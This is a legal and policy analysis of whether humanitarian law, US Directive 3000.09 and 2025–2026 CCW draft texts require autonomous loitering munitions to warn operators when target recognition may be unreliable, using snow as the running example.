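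The Protocol also presumes that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not serving a military one. A farm trailer is such an object, but the operator doubts that the object is a trailer at all, so it is debatable whether the presumption applies. Sari thinks that software can apply the rule on doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Over snow, this works only if the software's confidence falls when its answers become less accurate, and the tests described earlier show that it often does not.

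### When a problem "becomes apparent"

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, explains that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates when circumstances change. The ICRC gave a similar reason for its 1973 draft, noting that observations made during planning might prove partly wrong.

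Suppose the munition sends the message "Unfamiliar ground: vehicle recognition may be unreliable". The message does not identify the target as civilian, and the article does not specify to whom a problem must become apparent. The article can be read in several ways, which give different answers for a munition over snow.

The narrowest reading requires actual knowledge by a person who can stop the attack. The alert alone would not create a duty, because the operator would know only that the software may be wrong. The duty would begin when the operator looked at the picture and recognised a trailer. This reading is easy to apply, but an armed force could escape the duty by switching off the detector, or an operator could escape it by looking away.

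Under a more objective reading, the test is what a reasonable person in the operator's position would have concluded from the available information. The weight of an alert then depends on how often the detector's alerts are true. If only 16 per cent are, as in the earlier example of a rare condition, one alert makes little apparent. Even a true alert establishes only that the ground is unfamiliar. But an alert together with a clear picture of a trailer's wheels and drawbar would make the mistake apparent under this test, even if the operator never looked at the picture.

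The choice between these two readings would have mattered in the case of the USS Vincennes. Consoles on the ship displayed the airliner's correct altitude as it climbed, but the captain heard reports that it was descending. If the law requires actual knowledge, the climb was never apparent to him. Under the objective reading, investigators would ask whether a reasonable crew would have checked a console in the 20 to 30 seconds between the first such report and the decision to fire.

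The duty to verify is a better basis for requiring a pause than the argument that serious doubt triggers the duty to suspend. Sari argues that the duty to verify lasts until the weapon engages its target. If the munition can safely circle while the operator checks the picture, the operator should make it circle, whether or not anything has become apparent. The word "suspend" lends some support to the argument from doubt, since the main reason to suspend an attack instead of cancelling it is to find out more. But "apparent" normally means more than "doubtful", and if doubt were enough, an enemy could halt attacks by laying out objects that trigger the detector.

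The last possibility is that a fact can count as apparent when the weapon detects it. This matters most when the munition has no radio link and nobody learns anything after launch. SIPRI reports Germany's view that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself. Jensen goes further and argues that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence they generate themselves. The ICRC, by contrast, insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine.

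People choose the threshold for a score and decide what happens when the score passes it, though passing it is not knowledge in any ordinary sense. For a munition without a communications link, the sensible legal question is whether those people chose reasonably, given the information they had before launch. Answering this doesn't require deciding whether software can know anything.

The objective reading seems the best of the four. Under it, people cannot escape the duty by deliberately staying ignorant, but they do not have to stop for every false alarm. Operators may also have to respond differently to the same message, depending on how reliable the detector has been and what else they can see.

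The person who receives the alert may not be able to stop the attack. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations that Jensen quotes, states that an operator monitoring a target network while a cyber attack awaits approval must report any important change to the commander as soon as possible. By analogy, a drone operator without an abort button should pass the alert to someone who has one.

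### Alerts before and after a target appears

In the ten-second attack described earlier, a busy operator's abort order could easily arrive too late. The law requires only what is possible, so the operator breaks no duty by failing to stop an attack that nobody could have stopped. The people who chose the munition may still have broken one. The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon's speed cannot excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the alert always comes too late and a remotely piloted drone could have done the same job, the law may have required them to use the drone.

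An alert that arrives before any vehicle appears raises a different problem, because Article 57(2)(b) concerns a particular target and the munition has not selected one yet. It is also disputed whether an attack is already under way. The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. According to SIPRI, the United States considers that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

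Either view should lead to much the same result in practice. If the attack has begun, the commander has to keep gathering information where feasible and be ready to cancel. If it hasn't, the commander is still deciding whether to attack and must first do everything feasible to verify the target. In both cases, a commander who has minutes to spare and a working link has little excuse for letting the munition keep searching without a check.

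Article 51(4) may impose a stricter duty. It prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited. The ICRC applies this rule to a user who activates a weapon without knowing what in the area, other than enemy military vehicles, might trigger a strike. It compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to firing blind.

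The clearest legal effect of the snow alert may therefore be on the next launch. At the first launch, the commander might have believed in good faith that recognition worked over snow. After the alert, the commander knows that the test results may not apply. Sending a second munition over the same snow, without checking the first one's images or ruling out civilian vehicles, would be much harder to defend.

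An alert would make no legal difference for some weapons. Experts at a 2022 SIPRI workshop broadly agreed that the law already forbids weapons that are "predictably unpredictable", such as one that targets everything that moves. The maker's description of the Bakhmut test, in which the drones were to kill everything they found in an area, comes close to that. If such a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, warning its operator that the ground looks unfamiliar would not make its use lawful.

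### Unfamiliar does not mean unlawful

The detector measures how far an image differs from the training images, not whether the target is lawful. An enemy tank in the snow may trigger an alert and still be a lawful target.

A weapon may also give no alert about a person whom the law protects. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, who could look to a weapon's sensors like one raising a rifle to shoot. Both movements could be common in the training images, in which case a detector of unfamiliar data would be unlikely to react to either.

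The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that an attack is lawful. An operator who saw a trailer on the screen and let the attack continue could not use the missing alert as a defence. The ICRC likewise holds that having technical safeguards does not in itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

### Whether the law requires an alert function

Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, and Jensen quotes the researchers Horowitz and Scharre, who trace weapons of this kind back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. If a weapon were unlawful because its user could not stop it after launch, armies would have to give up most of their guns. IHL also sets no maximum failure rate. Some experts at the SIPRI workshop regarded fail-safes as characteristics of a weapon, not as feasible precautions, and held that an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop may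 still be lawful in limited circumstances.

The comparison with a shell is weaker than it looks, because the facts have little time to change while a shell is in flight. If a shell takes 30 seconds to reach a patch of ground 100 metres square, and civilian vehicles arrive at the rate used earlier, one per square kilometre per hour, the chance that one enters the patch during the flight is about 1 in 12,000. For a munition that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, the chance of at least one arrival was 86 per cent. The gunner also chose where the shell would land, while the munition's operator does not know what it will select.

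Jensen favours allowing autonomous weapons and denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting. But he argues that all such weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, either on outside evidence or on their own. He treats this ability as partly a design requirement, for states to test before they field the weapon. His position is in tension with his remark that some attacks cannot be stopped after launch.

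The ICRC goes further and wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. If two such weapons are available and only one allows intervention, the duty to choose the less harmful means may require using that one. The ICRC presents supervision partly as a consequence of existing law and partly as something a new treaty should make explicit, so the requirement to supervise is less settled than the duty to cancel.

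The ICRC also wants commanders, when they activate a weapon, to assess every strike it might make anywhere in its area for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Snow in January is foreseeable, so a commander who sends a munition trained on summer conditions over it has failed this test before any detector fires, even if a later alert limits the damage.

Sari objects that nobody can complete this task in advance, because verification concerns the particular object that the weapon is about to hit, and no such object exists at activation. If people had to make every legal assessment themselves before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that the ICRC itself does not accept. Sari therefore thinks that people may delegate parts of verification to the weapon if it performs them well enough. Other things being equal, the law still requires people to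 verify when they can do so more reliably than the weapon and their involvement is feasible.

Two existing weapons illustrate what this delegation involves. According to its manufacturer, the Israeli Harpy munition compares radar signals with a stored list of enemy systems and automatically aborts if the radar stops transmitting. The signal it detects also defines its target. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose recognition software learns what its targets look like. The bomb's reliability depends on how well those learned features match the legal category. Snow exposes the same weakness in the circling munition, so the case for a detector of unfamiliar data is much stronger for learned recognition than for a list of radar signals.

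Sari is right that a commander cannot check a vehicle that nobody has found yet. But the ICRC's test is workable if the limits are tight enough that almost anything the weapon might strike would be a lawful target, as with enemy warships in an area closed to civilian traffic. An alert is then useful as a sign that one of those limits no longer holds.

Sari describes three ways to meet the duties that remain after activation. The weapon can send its information to a person, make the assessment itself, or abort whenever it detects a concern. An alert serves the first, and aborting by default serves the third. Either can be enough in the right conditions, so the law does not seem to require every autonomous weapon to alert a person. It does require people to be able to justify using a weapon without such alerts, which gets harder as the search becomes longer and the area less predictable.

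### Testing alerts in a weapons review

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC expects reviewers to examine the weapon in its normal or expected conditions of use and to understand it well enough to anticipate its effects. If a manufacturer relies on an alert to make the munition acceptable, reviewers should test the alert as part of the weapon, together with the people who will respond to it.

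| What to test | How to test it | What should worry reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Add snow, faults and civilian vehicles to trial flights | The detector fails to react where recognition also fails |
| False alarms | Fly long missions in approved conditions | Alerts arrive more often than a crew can check them |
| Time | Measure the slowest responses as well as the average | The abort order often arrives too late |
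| Understanding | Give real crews other work and do not announce the alerts | Crews cannot explain what an alert means |
| Lost link | Block the radio before and during an attack | The munition continues although the detector has fired |

Tests should report the share of mistaken attacks that the crew stops, rather than the share that the detector flags. Suppose that testers stage 100 attacks over snow in which the munition is about to hit the wrong vehicle. The detector flags 90 of them, 75 of the alerts leave enough time to act, and the crew stops 60 attacks. The alert has therefore prevented 60 per cent of the mistakes. IHL sets no acceptable number, so reviewers must judge whether the remaining 40 are tolerable in the expected conditions. Here it would be sensible to ban launches over snow and keep the alert as a backup in case a crew breaks the ban by mistake.

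Reviewers should also write down what users need to know. The experts at the SIPRI workshop thought this should include which environmental factors affect the weapon, how and when users can intervene, and how likely the weapon is to malfunction or misidentify a target. A note such as "Vehicle recognition is untested over snow" is more useful to a commander than a description of the detector's mathematics.

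According to the ICRC, a weapon that has already been reviewed needs a new review if a modification alters how it functions. Retraining the recognition network should count as such a modification, because the photograph benchmarks showed that the same energy score can perform very differently on a retrained network of the same design. Changing the alert threshold should also count, even if nobody touches the recognition software, because a unit that raises the threshold to get fewer alerts is using a weapon that the reviewers never tested.

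Even thorough reviewers cannot test every battlefield condition, and the ICRC warns that reviews are no substitute for international rules. Jensen relies heavily on reviews but concedes that states do not always carry them out.

### Responsibility after an ignored, disabled or excessive alert

According to SIPRI, states and experts seem to agree that an incident does not violate humanitarian law if it resulted from an unintended and unforeseen malfunction or mistake and the attacking side had taken enough care, but they have not settled how much care is enough. An alert can weaken both parts of this defence, because it is evidence that someone had notice of a problem and a reason to check.

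Ignoring an alert is not in itself a war crime. An operator who recognises a trailer and deliberately lets the munition hit it has probably committed one. An operator who dismisses the same warning after 40 false alarms has made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. An operator who knows that the danger is serious and takes the risk anyway falls between these two cases. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted such recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge.

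Commanders can also be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes. A record of ignored alerts could help prove what a commander should have known. But this rule requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not cover a commander whose operators only made honest mistakes.

Most failures to act on an alert would therefore be matters for military discipline. Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who wants armed forces to use administrative inquiries and sanctions more often, partly because most crimes require intent. The reprimand that the board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 is one such sanction. An inquiry can also lead to a better display or new training, which a criminal conviction would not.

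**Disabling an alert** removes a precaution, so whoever switches it off, for whatever reason, must be able to show that the remaining precautions were adequate. A unit may have a good reason if the detector is broken and a drone crew now checks each target instead, but not if the purpose was to stop operators from learning about problems. An operator who never knew that the alert was off is much less to blame.

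**Excessive alerts** shift responsibility towards the people who designed, approved and fielded the system. Nobody can investigate 30 false alarms a minute, so it would be hard to argue that an operator who missed the one true alert among them failed to do what was feasible. Jensen reads "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to include people involved in a weapon's research, review and approval, and concludes that no accountability gap remains. Participants in the SIPRI workshop, however, generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack does not, on its face, cover a weapon's development. Even on Jensen's reading, a court might struggle to convict anyone when dozens of people each contributed a small part of the mistake.

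A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the Protocol, it is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. If it fields a munition whose alerts no crew can handle, or lets units switch the alerts off without another safeguard, it may have failed to take feasible precautions even if every individual acted in good faith. The state must still have breached an obligation, so it is not responsible under these rules for an accident if it took enough care.

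Proving a breach after the strike on the trailer would require evidence of when the alert arrived, who saw it, how often earlier alerts had been false and whether anyone had changed the threshold. The state that launched the munition would normally hold all of this evidence.

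## Official rules and draft treaty texts on alerts

The main US policy on autonomous weapons and the drafts from UN talks in Geneva contain no rule on when a weapon must warn someone, or how early, although some of their clauses would be hard to meet without an alert. Such a rule would make it easier for an inquiry to judge a missed warning.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out how the American armed forces may design, approve and use autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not prohibit these weapons.

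As noted at the start, a weapon that cannot keep to its intended limits must end the engagement or get operator input. Those limits cover time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so snow would probably fall outside them if officials had approved the munition only for summer.

A munition that turned away over snow without asking or telling the operator would also comply. Either way, something has to detect that the munition has left its limits. A clock can do this for a time limit and a satellite receiver for a permitted area, but detecting snow requires a thermometer or a detector of unfamiliar images, and the directive mentions neither.

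The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), differs in several places that matter for alerts.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
| Feedback on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
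| Checks before fielding | No monitoring regime | A regime to monitor changes in environment, data and use |
| Lost radio link | A rule for some semi-autonomous weapons | No equivalent rule |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" may be the most important. Under the older wording, a munition that sent a request over a jammed channel had arguably sought input, and might then have continued the engagement. Under the newer wording, it must receive an answer to continue, so if none comes, the engagement has to end. This is the "stop unless approved" design described earlier, though the directive does not discuss unanswered requests.

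"Transparent feedback on system status" is much vaguer, because the directive defines neither "transparent" nor "status". A screen showing the battery level and "tank, 90 per cent" might satisfy the clause, even though the operator would learn nothing about the snow. A stricter reviewer could argue that a weapon's status includes whether its software is receiving the kind of data it was tested on.

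For weapons that use AI, the directive adds the department's 2020 ethical principles. One of them calls for systems that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and for a way to switch off any system that starts behaving in unintended ways. This principle covers the detection of consequences rather than conditions. Once the munition has hit a trailer, the consequence is obvious and a warning is useless. The wording also leaves open whether the weapon or its users must do the detecting. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched, contains nearly the same safeguard and has the same weakness.

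The monitoring regime fits the problem better. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs senior approval, three top officials must verify that a regime is in place to identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This covers both unfamiliar conditions and misuse. But the monitoring need not happen on board the weapon. For example, a team that studied flight records once a month could notice that recognition was failing over snow and ban winter launches, but only after at least one munition had already put people at risk.

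Some weapons do not need that senior approval. They include supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. By definition, their operators must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon has failed. They can do this only if they watch constantly or get a warning in time, so an alert is nearly essential in practice. The directive's general rules on interfaces and testing still apply to these weapons.

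The lost-link rule of 2012 applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. Those on unmanned platforms had to be designed not to choose new targets after losing communications. Dropping the rule had a limited effect, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets under jamming now counts as autonomous and normally needs senior approval, and a weapon that broke the old rule needed such approval as well. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from June 2026, similarly defines a weapon that guides itself in the last part of an attack as semi-autonomous only if a human operator still selects the targets.

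The directive also limits how cautious a weapon has to be. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Engineers may therefore accept a detector that misses some problems so that fewer attacks are lost to false alarms.

Commanders must also use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval. An officer who knowingly sent the summer munition over snow would probably violate the directive even before any alert arrived. A winter version would need a new senior review if its environment differed substantially from the approved one. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, including its check for a monitoring regime, in cases of urgent military need.

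### The December 2025 draft in Geneva

Directive 3000.09 covers only one country's armed forces, but rules for many countries could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the treaty's parties asked a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The result could therefore be a treaty or something weaker. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block any sentence.

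The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) contains no express duty to alert anyone. Several of its measures would work better with alerts, but a state could carry out each of them without any.

| What states should do | How a weapon could comply without an alert |
|---|---|
| Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A timer disarms it |
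| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The crew enters the limits before launch |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | The software cannot change them |
| Provide understandable interfaces | The screen shows clearly what the weapon is doing, but not whether its answers are reliable |
| Prevent and reduce automation bias | Operators take a training course |

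The "and/or" in the first row matters most. "And" would require every weapon to have both a way for people to deactivate it in time and a built-in mechanism to deactivate itself, whereas a timer alone would satisfy "or", even on a munition without a radio.

The draft also contained a stronger provision than these measures, a ban on using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The snow alert would have been useful evidence under that clause, because an operator who had just learned that recognition might be unreliable would have found it hard to argue that the next munition's effects were predictable.

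### What the experts cut and kept

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon and operational limits on time, space, scale and type of target, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the text as it was or strengthen it, but they cut it instead.

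*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, reports that a June draft included a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, but the adopted report did not. Israel had objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and that surprises are common on a battlefield. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

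The American argument is correct in that deleting a sentence from a draft does not repeal the existing law on indiscriminate attacks. But a general duty to obey the law gives engineers little guidance, whereas the deleted clause specified what designers and commanders had to be able to predict.

A requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons work also disappeared. Russia, India and Israel had argued that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was unachievable but still wanted weapons to be predictable.

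Without a traceability requirement, alerts could be harder to check after a strike. The Nottingham definition would have required a state to keep the munition's images and detector scores, which investigators of the drone attacks in Ukraine lacked. States can still keep these records voluntarily, and humanitarian law still requires them to investigate possible war crimes.

한겨레21 lists two more deletions that affect alerts. One was a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, which would have restricted the damage from an unnoticed fault. The other was a review of changes to a weapon's recognition and targeting functions. Under that clause, a state that retrained the munition's network might have had to check whether its old detector still worked.

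The clause on mission parameters may have survived in some form. The magazine lists it among the deletions, but according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said hours before the adoption that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being".

A week later, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the adopted text at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He mentioned measures for control and human judgement, for reducing risks and for accountability, but did not list them. Deactivation, understandable interfaces and action against automation bias would fit under those headings, but his summary does not show whether the December wording on any of them survived.

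A change of wording also weakens the case for alerts. The December draft asked states to ensure that operators and commanders understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would only require that people *can* understand. An alert at the right moment would do more to meet the December standard than a note on page 200 of a manual saying that target recognition is untested over snow, though the note might be enough to meet the revised one.

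The other change was from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Pakistan had earlier described human control as the ability to carry out a person's judgement, for example by stopping an attack in progress. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A state could argue that software which aborts an attack is a form of control, and that nobody needs to be told about the abort. Such software may be the best available safeguard for a weapon without a radio link, but it would be a poor reason to leave the operator uninformed when the weapon has a working link.

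The report's broader description of an autonomous weapon covers weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover equipment that a weapon does not strictly need, and could make that equipment subject to legal review. His example of what the old wording left out is a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. If the munition's snow warning depended on such a station, reviewers would have more reason to test the two together. The chair, however, held that the new words mean the same as the old ones.

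### What the ICRC wanted back

Before that final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the July draft's measures on human control and its requirements for predictability. It also asked them to restore a limit, already removed, that allowed states to use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

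The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers and a protected object afterwards, but it looks the same throughout, so a detector of unfamiliar images would not react to the change. A tank rarely changes status like this, so the limit would remove many of the cases in which an alert cannot help.

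The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would remove another difficult case, the soldier who is surrendering or wounded. Neither proposal would help when the munition's software mistakes a trailer for a tank, because the crew would have entered a permitted type of target.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse their report and decide by consensus how the work should continue. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, more than 70 states were by then ready to negotiate from the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. The chair put the number of parties at 128, so the 66 were a narrow majority, too few to decide the matter under the consensus rule.

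Austria was among the supporters, although its delegate regretted the deletion of "important paragraphs". It argued that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient foundation for a treaty. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

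Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that there was no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form it takes. That would also let each state decide whether its operators need alerts.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the report with reservations. Its delegate insisted that the text created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The delegate also said that references to control did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. That reading is reasonable, but under it the report would not oblige a state to keep open the radio link that an alert depends on.

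On 20 November the conference extended the experts' drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The parties did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, and left the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

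Supporters of alerts therefore have about two years to propose a clause on them. The clause would probably meet resistance. At the September session, some states found "traceability" too unclear, and they are unlikely to accept a duty to warn without a long argument about what counts as a warning.

### Legal force and missing numbers

These texts differ greatly in what happens if a state or an official disregards them.

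| Text | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Treaty in force | States that have joined |
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | The US Department of Defense |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | No state is legally bound |
| HALO Act | Bill | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| September 2026 report | Agreed elements for further work | Nobody, except where it repeats existing law |

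The directive has more practical effect than its status suggests, because officials can refuse to approve a weapon that does not meet it. But the department can rewrite it. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to notify its defence committees of any change within 30 days, which lets them object to the change but not veto it.

None of the texts sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum number of false alarms or a time by which an alert must arrive. The directive gives no figures for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it does task an under secretary with overseeing them, so the department may have figures for particular weapons.

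A usable requirement for the circling munition could be short. For example, the detector must send an alert on at least 95 of 100 flights over untested ground, raise fewer than one false alarm in ten hours over approved ground, and warn at least 30 seconds before impact. Those 30 seconds would cover the average response time of the busy pilots whose alarms were often false, plus the radio delays and the turn.

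Testers could check these figures with a manageable number of flights. If the detector sent an alert on all of 59 separate flights over untested ground, they could be 95 per cent confident that it met the first requirement (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). About 30 hours over approved ground without a false alarm would give them the same confidence that it met the second. Both results would apply only to the kinds of ground and weather in the trials.

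A treaty could require each state to set its own figures for alerts, such as minimum warning time, before approving each weapon, test the weapon and its crew against them, and keep the results for investigators. This would avoid the problems of putting the numbers in the treaty itself. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles cannot give 30 seconds' warning, a limit that suits today's detectors may be too lenient in five years, and an enemy could use a published threshold to design decoys.
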